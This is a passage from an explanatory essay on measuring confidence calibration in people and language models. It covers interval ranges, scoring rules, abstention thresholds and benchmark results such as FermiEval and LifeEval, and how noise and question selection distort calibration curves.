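| 90% | 59% | 59% |
| 99% | 59% | 80% |

An evaluator who asks only for 90% ranges can't tell these two apart. With 50% ranges, the first respondent looks underconfident, while the second is still overconfident by 24 points. Ranges that don't widen from 50% to 90% suggest that the respondent isn't using the requested confidence level. If the ranges widen by about the right factor but coverage is still too low, miscalibrated belief is the more likely cause. Many respondents will fall in between.

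Comparisons work best when the confidence levels are far apart and each is given to a separate group of people, or to a model in a separate session. Someone who sees both requests may widen the second range only because a different number seems to call for a different answer.

The same test works in reverse. The evaluator sets the width and checks whether the stated confidence rises as the range widens, for instance by asking how likely an estimate is to be within 5 years of the truth and then within 20.

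An evaluation can also ask for several percentiles of the same quantity. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues had 1,147 people make forecasts, some of them by giving the values that the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. The outer two values form a 90% range and the 25% and 75% values form a 50% range, so an evaluator can compare the two ranges within each answer. Some people gave values that were in reverse order or that rose and then fell. These answers must come from misunderstanding the format, because nobody can believe that an exchange rate has a 5% chance of being 100 or less and a 25% chance of being 90 or less.

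Most people probably understood the percentile questions, since their accuracy was more consistent on these than when they assigned probabilities to fixed bands. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 for percentiles and 0.26 for bands. Some of that consistency could come from the same people misunderstanding the percentiles both times.

### How people respond to the level

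Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, ran five experiments with general-knowledge questions. People gave ranges of about the same width whether the instructions called for high or low confidence, in numbers or in words. The 90% ranges therefore looked very overconfident, and the 50% ranges much less so. People were also less overconfident when they chose a range without an assigned confidence level.

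Teigen and Jørgensen also asked people how confident they were in their own ranges. For 90% ranges, the stated confidence could be 50% or less, and the share of ranges that contained the true value was even lower.

The evaluator can use this second answer to split the gap between the requested confidence level and the actual coverage. Suppose someone's 90% ranges have 40% coverage, and when asked afterwards, the person is 50% confident in them. Of the 50-point gap, 40 points are the difference between the requested level and the person's own confidence, and only the remaining 10 look like belief miscalibration.

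In *Do we measure overconfidence?*, Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016) varied the requested confidence level and found that it had no effect on how confident people were in the ranges they gave. This is evidence against the idea that the follow-up question creates all the doubt it measures by prompting people to rethink their ranges. If people had followed the instruction and then had second thoughts, they should still have been more confident in ranges requested at a higher level. Confidence also varied widely from person to person, so an evaluator who assigns everyone the same 90% will misjudge some people far more than others.

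Asking about a whole set of ranges gives a similar result. The essay co-written by Mandelkern describes an experiment in which people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated how many were right. The average estimate was six, whereas anyone who had followed the instruction should have expected nine.

Some people's ranges are well calibrated at one confidence level. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Budescu and Du found in 2007 that 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. Beliefs that are simply too narrow can't produce this pattern, because they would make the ranges too narrow at every level. We would expect it if people widen their ranges too little as the level rises. An evaluator could have reported overconfidence, good calibration or underconfidence in the same people, depending on the level tested.

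### Why people's ranges are too narrow

The essay's own explanation is that people prefer informative answers. If we divide the possible populations of the United Kingdom into ten bands, "60 to 80 million" rules out eight of them and "50 to 100 million" only five. In conversation the narrower answer is usually more useful, even though it is more likely to be wrong. When a question asks how confident someone is, "95%" is no more informative than "50%", so the same preference doesn't raise the confidence they report. On this account, people give narrower ranges than their beliefs support, and much of the measured overconfidence isn't genuine.

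One reader of the essay objected that everyday habits don't excuse ignoring an explicit request for a 90% range. The author replied that most experiments give people no reason to break the habit, because good ranges are hard to reward. If an experimenter pays for coverage of exactly 90%, the best strategy is to give nine absurdly wide ranges and one that is certain to miss.

But there is a solution, the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For a range from $L$ to $U$ with a nominal level of $1-\alpha$, it is

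$$\text{score} = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance by which the range misses the truth})$$

and lower is better. At 90%, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each unit of distance costs 20 points. Raising the upper limit by one unit adds 1 point of width and saves 20 points whenever the truth lies beyond it, so it pays to keep going until the chance of the truth lying above the limit is down to 5%. The same goes for the lower limit, which makes an honest 90% range the best answer.

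A rival explanation is that the overconfidence comes from how people use memory. In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), the psychologists Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin compared people who produced ranges with people who judged how likely given ranges were to contain the truth. People who produced ranges showed the usual overconfidence, but the overconfidence almost disappeared when people evaluated the same ranges. They suggest that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative of all the possibilities.

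A little arithmetic shows why this would affect the two tasks differently. Suppose someone recalls $n$ cases and uses the lowest and highest as limits. If the true value is as likely as any of the recalled cases to be the lowest or the highest of the whole set, then

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{2}{n+1} = \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With four cases, coverage is 60%, although every case the person can think of lies inside the range. It would take 19 cases to reach 90%. If the same person instead judges a ready-made range that contains 60% of all the possibilities, then on average 60% of the cases they recall will fall inside it, so their judgment will be imprecise but not biased towards overconfidence.

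A small sample can also explain why 90% and 99% ranges look alike, because four cases can't distinguish them, but it can't easily explain why people's 50% ranges are as wide as their 90% ranges. A person with four cases could still give a narrower range by using the middle two as limits. Teigen and Jørgensen's finding that widths stayed stable across high and low confidence levels therefore fits better with people ignoring the level.

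Asking for each limit separately improves coverage. In a comparison of 80% ranges cited in Mandelkern's essay, coverage was 39% when people gave both limits together and 57% when they gave one at a time. Teigen and Jørgensen recommend separate "more than" and "less than" questions, or asking for improbably low and high values. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* suggests that thinking about the limits separately brings more varied evidence to mind. That explanation requires the question about the lower limit to prompt people to recall unusually low cases, because in the simple model above, a fresh set of four ordinary cases for each limit would leave coverage at about 60%.

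Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman, in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), also found that the degree of overconfidence depended heavily on how they asked for the range. Random variation in width explained some of the overconfidence, but the main cause was that ranges were systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range that narrow contains the true answer only 39% of the time.

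*True overconfidence in interval estimates* tests another possible explanation, that some people know less than others and make random errors. It included forecasts for artificially generated charts, about which nobody could have special knowledge. The researchers could calculate how much probability each range contained instead of waiting to see whether it was right. The ranges were still too narrow, which is good evidence against differences in knowledge as the cause, but people who ignored the confidence level they were asked for would have produced the same result.

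### FermiEval and its answer key

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, which tests the ranges language models give for rough estimation problems, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Models answer with a range between two whole powers of ten. On 500 test questions, nominal 99% ranges contained the answer key's value only 65% of the time on average.

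GPT-4o-mini's results are the most informative because the researchers also built ranges from its token probabilities. They asked the model for a single power of ten, looked up the probability of each possible reply, and added replies to the range from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeded the nominal level.

| Nominal level | Coverage of the model's stated ranges | Coverage of ranges built from token probabilities |
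|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

With 500 questions, chance alone can easily shift coverage by two or three points, so the stated ranges show no clear response to the confidence level. A model with uniformly narrow beliefs would have covered noticeably more answers at 99% than at 90%. The token probabilities contained more uncertainty than the stated ranges, and the researchers applied the level to those probabilities themselves, so the model didn't have to interpret "99%".

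Two things complicate the comparison. The ranges built from token probabilities had a worse interval score at 90% (33.3 against 27.9), so their extra coverage came from being much wider. The method also includes an optional step that spreads the probabilities out by an amount fitted to questions with known answers. If the coverage figures include that step, part of the improvement comes from the correction rather than the model.

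*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) offers further evidence that models carry information about their own uncertainty. The researchers trained a small program to read a model's internal activations and predict the spread of the numbers it would give if asked repeatedly. The predicted ranges contained close to the intended share of the model's answers, but they were not tested against the true values, so a model that kept giving the same wrong number would still pass.

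Epstein and colleagues explain the flat coverage with what they call a perception tunnel. They assume that a model infers a reasonable spread of possible answers, but that each time it responds it perceives only a random slice containing a share $\beta$ of the probability, and treats that slice as the whole. A range with nominal level $1-\alpha$ then contains

$$\text{coverage} = \beta\,(1-\alpha)$$

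With $\beta$ at 65%, coverage should be 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, which is close to what GPT-4o-mini achieved. A model that ignores the level and always covers about 62% fits equally well. Asking the same question repeatedly could distinguish the two explanations. Under the perception tunnel explanation, the limits should vary a lot between attempts, and Epstein and colleagues prove that the 5th percentile of many lower limits and the 95th percentile of many upper limits would then form a correct 90% range. If the model instead gives a range of about the same width around the same best guess each time, combining its answers won't help much.

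Wrong answer keys limit the measured coverage any respondent can reach, just as they limit measured accuracy. If 10% of keys are wrong and lie far from the truth, perfectly calibrated 99% ranges will have a measured coverage of only 89%.

At least one FermiEval key seems to be wrong. The paper gives $10^{13}$ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometres, and a penny 19 millimetres across takes up about 3.6 square centimetres in a square grid, so the answer is about $3.3 \times 10^{14}$. A model that gave a range from $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ would be right but would be scored as a miss. Even a careful key-writer would have to choose between an exponent of 14, by rounding the 3.3 down, and 15, by writing the answer as about $10^{14.5}$ and rounding the exponent up.

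One wrong key isn't enough to tell how common wrong keys are, but they are unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. If every miss came from a wrong key, more than a third of the keys would have to be wrong. The ranges built from token probabilities also contained the answers in the same key 90% of the time, although wide ranges will contain some answers that are off by a single power of ten.

GPT-4o-mini's interval score suggests that many of its misses were far off. At 99% confidence the score was 238, and each power of ten by which a range misses adds 200 points. Since 36% of the ranges missed, the average miss was roughly three powers of ten, or a factor of 1,000. A few enormous misses could account for much of that average. Unit or arithmetic errors are plausible causes, so the worst answers are worth reading before attributing the misses to miscalibration.

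### Newer models and forecasts

GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even when it came out in 2024. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 newer models on 1,000 forecasting questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search a collection of news articles before giving a 90% range. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%.

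These models do use the nominal level. When Qin and Andriushchenko left it out of the prompt, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. They also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. All three widened their ranges as the level rose, but not enough, and the shortfall grew with the level.

That makes belief miscalibration more plausible here than in FermiEval. The models also tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the truth, so their ranges partly tracked difficulty. But beliefs that are too narrow by a constant factor can't fully explain the results, because the shortfall would then usually shrink somewhere between 90% and 95%, as the ranges neared complete coverage. The shortfall grew instead, which suggests that the models didn't fully adjust their ranges to the requested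 confidence level, or that some misses were too large for any reasonable widening to fix.

Large misses may come from misread units. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko calculate the interval score on logarithms, so a miss by a given factor gets the same penalty at any scale. With natural logarithms, answering in thousands when the key is in units adds about 138 points. For true answers above 100,000, most models had an average score above 10, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 23.7. If one answer in ten were off by a factor of 1,000, that would add almost 14 points to the average. But models can also badly misjudge large quantities without confusing the units, and only checking individual answers could show which happened.

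### Fixed widths and known probabilities

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reverses the test by fixing the width of the range and asking the model for its confidence. Each question in its LifeEval set gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model estimates the person's age at death and states how likely the estimate is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age.

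Life tables published by the US Social Security Administration give the chance of dying at each age, so the researchers can calculate the true probability that any estimate is right. Suppose a man has reached 90, and men who reach 90, 91 and 92 have a 16%, 18% and 20% chance of dying at those ages. His chance of surviving all three years is 0.84 × 0.82 × 0.80, or 55%, so an estimate that he will die at 91, give or take a year, has a 45% chance of being right. The researchers don't need to wait for anyone to die, and no single lucky or unlucky outcome affects the score.

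(The tables use death rates from 2022. A model that expects medicine to improve might sensibly guess a later age for a 25-year-old and score slightly worse for it.)

Across the 11 models, average confidence was 34.2% for estimates within one year, where the true probability was 9.6%. For estimates within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose when the range was wider, but by less than the true probability did.

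That average combines models that behaved very differently. Michael and colleagues measured how much each model's overconfidence rose as the best achievable probability fell. If the probability falls by 10 points and the model's confidence doesn't change, overconfidence rises by 10 points, which gives a slope of 1. If confidence also falls by 10 points, the slope is 0.

| Model | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | Slope | Answers with strong signs of memorised tables |
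|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.327 | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 | 71.5% |

Claude Haiku 3 was about 80% confident in its estimate of a man's age at death, whether the estimate had to be within one year or within 20. Both figures can't be its real beliefs, since a man is more likely to die within 20 years of a given age than within one. The 80% may reflect general trust in the estimate, or just a habit of writing 0.8. The 27-point gap between the model's average confidence and its accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it misjudges how much lifespans vary, though a user who took the 80% literally would still be misled. A small average gap would be no better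 evidence of good calibration, since a model that wrote 54% every time would have one.

The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average slope of 0.168, compared with 0.732 for the other six. The reasoning models' confidence clearly depended on the permitted error, so the evaluator has better grounds for treating any remaining gap as genuine miscalibration. For all five, mean confidence was within about four points of the true probability.

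Some of the models may have remembered the life tables instead of judging their own uncertainty. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every answer for signs of this, and it found strong signs in half or more of the answers from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3. It found almost none in answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 or from itself. A model isn't an ideal judge of its own answers, but Sonnet 3.7's slope stayed at about 0.18 when the researchers kept only the 692 answers with no sign of memorised figures. Claude Haiku 3's slope on its 731 such answers was 0.99.

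## Testing whether clearer instructions or rewards close the gap

An evaluator who suspects that respondents misunderstood the task can explain it more clearly and then measure the gap between confidence and accuracy again. The gap should shrink if misunderstanding caused it. If it remains after clear explanation, practice and real stakes, miscalibrated beliefs become the more likely cause.

If the gap survives a clearer explanation of the task, genuine miscalibration becomes a more likely cause, and how much more likely depends on how good the explanation is. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking that miscalibration and misunderstanding are equally likely, and that the explanation would close most of the gap 80% of the time if the cause is misunderstanding and 20% of the time if it is miscalibration. If the gap survives, the probability of miscalibration rises from 50% to 80%. With a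 vague explanation that would rarely correct a misunderstanding, the probability barely changes.

### Telling understanding from suggestion

A gap that shrinks is harder to interpret. Instructions that warn about overconfidence or use 60% as their example also hint that the evaluator wants lower numbers. A respondent can then lower every rating by ten points without understanding the scale any better.

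The evaluator can check for this by comparing how far confidence fell on right and on wrong answers. Imagine 100 answers, 60 of them right, and two new instructions that each cut the gap by 10 points:

| | Mean confidence, right answers | Mean confidence, wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 90% | 85% | +28 points |
| Instruction A | 80% | 75% | +18 points |
| Instruction B | 88% | 63% | +18 points |

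Instruction A only shifted the numbers. Instruction B made respondents doubt mainly the answers that deserved it, so their ratings now carry more information.

An equal drop in confidence across all answers doesn't prove that the examples in the explanation prompted people to give lower numbers. A respondent who used to write 90 for a belief of 80% would also lower every number by the same amount after learning what the scale means. To tell these two causes apart, the evaluator can give another group the same explanation with 95% in the examples instead of 60%. If that group reports higher confidence than the first, people are following the examples. Easy questions also help, because people are often underconfident on them, so a hint to be less confident would make their calibration worse.

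Some instructions change the belief being reported. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that language models stated better-calibrated probabilities after producing several candidate answers. That request gives the model alternatives to consider but doesn't explain the task, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model had misunderstood it. Practice with feedback can also change beliefs, since people who learn that they got only seven out of ten right may become less confident as well as use the scale differently. Practice on known chances, such as draws from an urn, teaches people only how to use the scale.

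### A lesson on odds and an offer of bets

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein ran the classic experiments of this kind in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). They focused on answers people were sure of, where people seem least likely to misunderstand the scale.

In the first experiment, people answered general-knowledge questions in several formats and gave the probability that each answer was right. When they said they were certain, they were right only about 70% to 85% of the time.

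The second experiment tested whether people wrote 100% because a percentage scale leaves so little room near the top. People judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds, which have no upper limit. Many gave enormous odds. In a later experiment, the researchers first taught people what probabilities, odds and calibration mean, but people were still overconfident. Across the experiments with odds, answers given at 1,000 to 1 were right 81% to 88% of the time, rather than the 99.9% those odds imply. Answers given at a million to one were right 90% to 96% of the time.

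The researchers then offered a bet to find out whether people meant these numbers. For every answer to which a person had given odds of 50 to 1 or more, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag with 100 white chips and 2 red ones. The person would pay a dollar for each wrong answer and receive a dollar for each red chip. Anyone whose odds were honest and accurate could expect to at least break even, and most people agreed to play. But a person with 20 such answers, 15% of them wrong, would pay three dollars and could expect to get back about 40 cents.

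The bet shows roughly how much of the gap is exaggeration. Someone who writes "1,000 to 1" but only means "very sure" might still accept if they think they are at least 98% likely to be right. For people who accepted and understood the bet, loose use of odds can therefore explain only about two of the 12 to 19 points of overconfidence at 1,000 to 1. The rest looks like belief miscalibration. The bet is uninformative about those who declined, since they may have doubted their numbers or just disliked gambling.

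### Paying for honest numbers

An evaluation can also include stakes from the start, but the payment rule matters. Paying only for right answers gives respondents no reason to report their confidence honestly, and it can shrink the gap by making them work harder and get more answers right. Some rules reward exaggeration. Suppose respondents earn a share of the maximum payment equal to their stated confidence if they are right, and the rest of it if they are wrong. A respondent who is 80% sure would earn 68% of the maximum on average by reporting 80%, but 80% of it by reporting 100%.

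A *proper scoring rule* is one under which a respondent expects to do best by reporting exactly what they believe. The interval score does this for ranges. For a single probability, the best-known example is the quadratic rule. If the respondent reports $q$, the score is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&1-(1-q)^2 && \text{if the answer is right} \\
&1-q^2 && \text{if it is wrong}
\end{aligned}
$$

If the respondent's belief is $p$, the expected score works out to

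$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when $q = p$. With a belief of 80%, the scores are:

| Report | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If the score is an amount of money, someone who dislikes risk may still report 50% to guarantee a score of 75%. Economists therefore often use the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

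### When explaining the payment makes reports less honest

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this version of the rule on students. The screen showed the chance that a random draw had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and the students only had to report it. All of them were told that reporting honestly gave them the best chance of winning $8. The groups differed in how much they saw of the numbers behind that statement.

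| What students saw | False reports | False reports between the true chance and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff numbers | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Payoff numbers and a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No payoff numbers | 20.3% | 5.8% |

(These figures leave out the rounds in which the true chance was 50%.)

The explanation that should have encouraged honesty more than doubled the rate of false reports. Another group started without payoff numbers but saw after each round the chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. These figures include rounds with a true chance of 50%.

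The payoff table shows why. Moving from 80% to 70% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one point, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the less likely urn is the right one. Many people evidently like that protection. Others misunderstood the trade-off, like the student who stayed at 50% "because you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways".

Danz and colleagues attribute about 38% of the false reports in the first group to the task itself, because that many occurred even without payoff numbers. They attribute the other 62% to the incentives. The calculator results suggest that about 25 of those 62 points came from difficulty combining the two chances of winning.

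The distortion can change a study's conclusions. An earlier experiment had found that men were more overconfident than women about their performance, which helped explain why more men chose competitive pay. When Danz and colleagues repeated it with the same payment rule, the difference in confidence appeared only when participants saw no payoff numbers.

A confidence evaluation is open to the same mistake. Suppose people feel 85% sure of a set of answers and get 70% right. If a payoff table leads them to report 70%, they look perfectly calibrated, and the evaluator will think the reward corrected their overconfidence. On very hard questions, where people believe they are only 20% likely to be right, a payoff table that pulls their reports towards 50% would instead create overconfidence.

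The problem occurs with more than one payment method. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing the incentives of a different method also increased false reports, although people spent just as long on the task. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

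An evaluator who pays for accuracy should therefore tell respondents that they will earn the most by reporting honestly, and give the payoff details only on request. In the group without payoff numbers, only one student out of 60 asked for them. The evaluator should also include a few urn questions. If someone reports 70% when the screen shows 80%, the error must come from the reporting, and its size gives some idea of how far to trust that person's other numbers. However, a scoring rule can't correct for a misread question, so being able to score the LEAP item didn't reveal what its answers meant.

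### Stating a penalty or threshold to a language model

Evaluators can't pay a language model, but they can put a scoring rule in the prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The prompt sets a confidence threshold $t$ and asks the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of

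$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which would make answering worthwhile from 67% upwards, so a prompt with both numbers would contradict itself.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried such prompts on 4,326 short factual questions. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, stating the rule raised the average score of all four models:

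| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Some of the bad guesses therefore came from not knowing how the evaluator would score them. The models also declined more questions as the threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below the zero that a model would get by declining everything. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, but it could also happen if a model knows its chances of being right and fails to apply the threshold.

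In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded models' stated confidence as well as their decisions to answer or decline, which helps to separate miscalibration from task misreading. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, so the confidence needed to justify answering ranged from 9% to 99%. The models' stated confidence and how often they declined both changed little. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

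The problem is that the decisions about whether to answer stayed flat as the penalty for a mistake rose. Wang and colleagues also treat the flat confidence as part of the failure, but an honest probability shouldn't depend on the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 51%, far below the 91% or more needed to justify answering. Its decisions agreed with its own confidence only 19% of the time. When the researchers decided for it by applying the threshold to its stated confidence, its score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. An evaluator who looked only at how often the model answered would have thought it far more confident than it said it was.

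Models can also decline too often. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%, even though each question had four options and a random guess had a 25% chance of being right.

That paper also used an unusually well-explained confidence scale. The prompt gave a numerical range for each of ten phrases, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely", and defined each as the probability that the answer was right. To test whether an explanation like this improves calibration, an evaluator would have to give the same model the ten phrases without the ranges or the definition and compare the results.

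### Separating the threshold from the wording

A prompt that states a threshold usually does something else too, such as telling the model it may decline. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) dealt with this by offering "I don't know" in every version of its prompts, including those without a penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, varied the threshold and the permission to decline separately in 12 versions of small open models. One extra line told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

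| Threshold | Declined without the line | Declined with the line | Declined when Moon applied the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 93% | 54% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% | 83% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% | 96% |

The extra line had a large effect, while the threshold had almost no effect. An evaluator might conclude from the first column of results that the models were very overconfident, and from the second that they were very underconfident, even though the questions and models were the same.

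With this line, the models tended to decline the questions they were more likely to get wrong. The few answers they still gave were right 81% to 84% of the time, compared with 35% to 61% when they had to answer everything. But the number they declined depended on the wording, not the stated threshold.

For the last column, Moon had each model judge whether its own answer was right, corrected the resulting probabilities using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers whose corrected probability was above the threshold. The models' judgments therefore contained enough information to respond sensibly to the threshold. But the correction didn't always carry over. When Moon fitted it on one set of questions and applied it to a harder set, the results at 75% were worse than declining every question.

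Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare that number with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some of the models gave their own judgment about as much weight as the number they were given, so this isn't a pure test of whether they can apply a threshold. But even two larger models that scored 0.46 and 0.31 hardly changed how often they declined real questions.

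These results come from small models, and the frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the threshold. An evaluator can test any model the same way by changing only the threshold. If the model declines a question at 50% and answers it at 90%, a fixed belief can't explain both decisions. Without the extra line, Moon's models reversed their decisions this way on an average of 13.5% of questions.

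Training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Moon trained one model to follow two thresholds, but at a new threshold of 75% the model answered only 1% of questions. After Moon added a request to keep replies to a few words, the model answered more than 93%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a training method meant to make models adapt to any threshold stated in the prompt, and notes that an earlier method failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds.

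## Allowing for noise in the answers and for the choice of questions

A respondent who understands every question and the scale, and whose beliefs are all correct, can still produce a calibration curve that looks wrong. Either random slips in the reported numbers or an unusual set of questions can cause this on its own.

### How noise bends the calibration curve

Suppose someone answers 1,000 questions, with a 60% chance of being right on each of 500 questions and a 90% chance on each of the other 500. They know which questions are which, but on a quarter of the questions in each half they write the other percentage as their confidence by mistake.

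| | True chance 60% | True chance 90% | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 60% | 375 answers | 125 answers | 67.5% |
| Reported 90% | 125 answers | 375 answers | 82.5% |
| Mean report | 67.5% | 82.5% | |

Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the confidence gap is zero. But answers reported at 90% confidence are right only 82.5% of the time, and those reported at 60% are right 67.5% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.075, and an evaluator would probably conclude that the respondent's beliefs are too extreme.

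The bottom row groups the same answers by their true chance, and the pattern reverses. The reports average 82.5% where the true chance is 90%, which looks underconfident, and 67.5% where it is 60%, which looks overconfident. Both patterns are regression to the mean. A high report is more likely than a low one to contain an upward slip, so the belief behind it is usually less extreme than the report.

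Psychologists who studied how people revise their opinions calculated the correct probability, averaged people's reports at each value of it, and generally found people too cautious. Those who studied calibration grouped answers by reported probability instead and found people overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that the same data can produce both results, and that a model of correct judgments with random error added reproduces the typical patterns.

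Whether random error counts as genuine miscalibration depends on where it comes from. In the example, the respondent believes 60% and writes 90. But a person's belief may itself vary, so that they really feel 90% sure of some answers that have a 60% chance of being right. The table would look the same, but beliefs held at 90% would be right only 82.5% of the time, which is genuine miscalibration. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, made the related complaint that researchers who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to use the word differently from the psychologists who set out to explain overconfidence.

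### Why hard questions seem to produce overconfidence

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. On questions with two options, the change from one to the other usually comes at an accuracy of about 75%. The obvious explanation is that people don't adjust their confidence enough for difficulty. But a line fitted through the results of many tests, with accuracy on one axis and the confidence gap on the other, has the slope

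$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{cov}(\text{confidence},\ \text{accuracy})}{\text{var}(\text{accuracy})} - 1$$

The fraction is how many points mean confidence rises when measured accuracy rises by one point. Whenever it is below 1, overconfidence is greater on harder tests. Several things other than bad judgment push it below 1.

Luck can make even a perfectly calibrated respondent look overconfident on the tests where it scores low. Suppose such a respondent takes many tests of 20 questions. The tests differ in difficulty, so its expected accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and its mean confidence varies along with it. Luck on 20 questions adds a further standard deviation of about 10 points to the measured accuracy, and the respondent can't foresee it. Luck then accounts for about half of the variance in measured accuracy, so the slope of overconfidence against measured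 accuracy is about −0.5. A score 10 points below average will typically come with about 5 points of apparent overconfidence.

The ends of the scale have a similar effect. On a two-option test with a scale from 50 to 100, someone who guesses every answer should always report 50. Their reports can slip only upwards. If the slips follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 14 points and anything below 50 becomes 50, the mean report is about 56. Someone who knows every answer can slip only downwards and will look underconfident by a similar amount. Noise can therefore shift even the mean gap when most beliefs lie near one end of the scale.

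Selecting questions by their results distorts measured calibration most directly. If someone predicts heads on every toss of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, they should be 80% confident on each toss. An evaluator who later labels the tosses that landed heads "easy" and those that landed tails "hard" will find the person underconfident by 20 points on the easy tosses and overconfident by 80 points on the hard ones. Sorting quiz questions by how many people got them right is a milder version of the same mistake.

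In the LessWrong survey, for example, respondents looked very overconfident on some of the ten questions and very underconfident on others when the organiser analysed them one at a time. Across all ten, after regrading, mean confidence was 47.9% and accuracy was 44.0%. A single question can be unreliable even with many respondents. If most people can name only one racehorse, they will give that name with perhaps 30% confidence, and if it happens to be the right answer, a thousand people will all look badly underconfident.

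In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle worked out the exact conditions under which the effect occurs and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all realistic situations. Finding the effect in new data is therefore weak evidence that the respondents misjudge difficulty.

### Sampled questions and selected questions

People who write quizzes like questions with surprising answers. They are more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which nearly everyone gets wrong, than to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that this habit produces much of the overconfidence that psychologists had measured.

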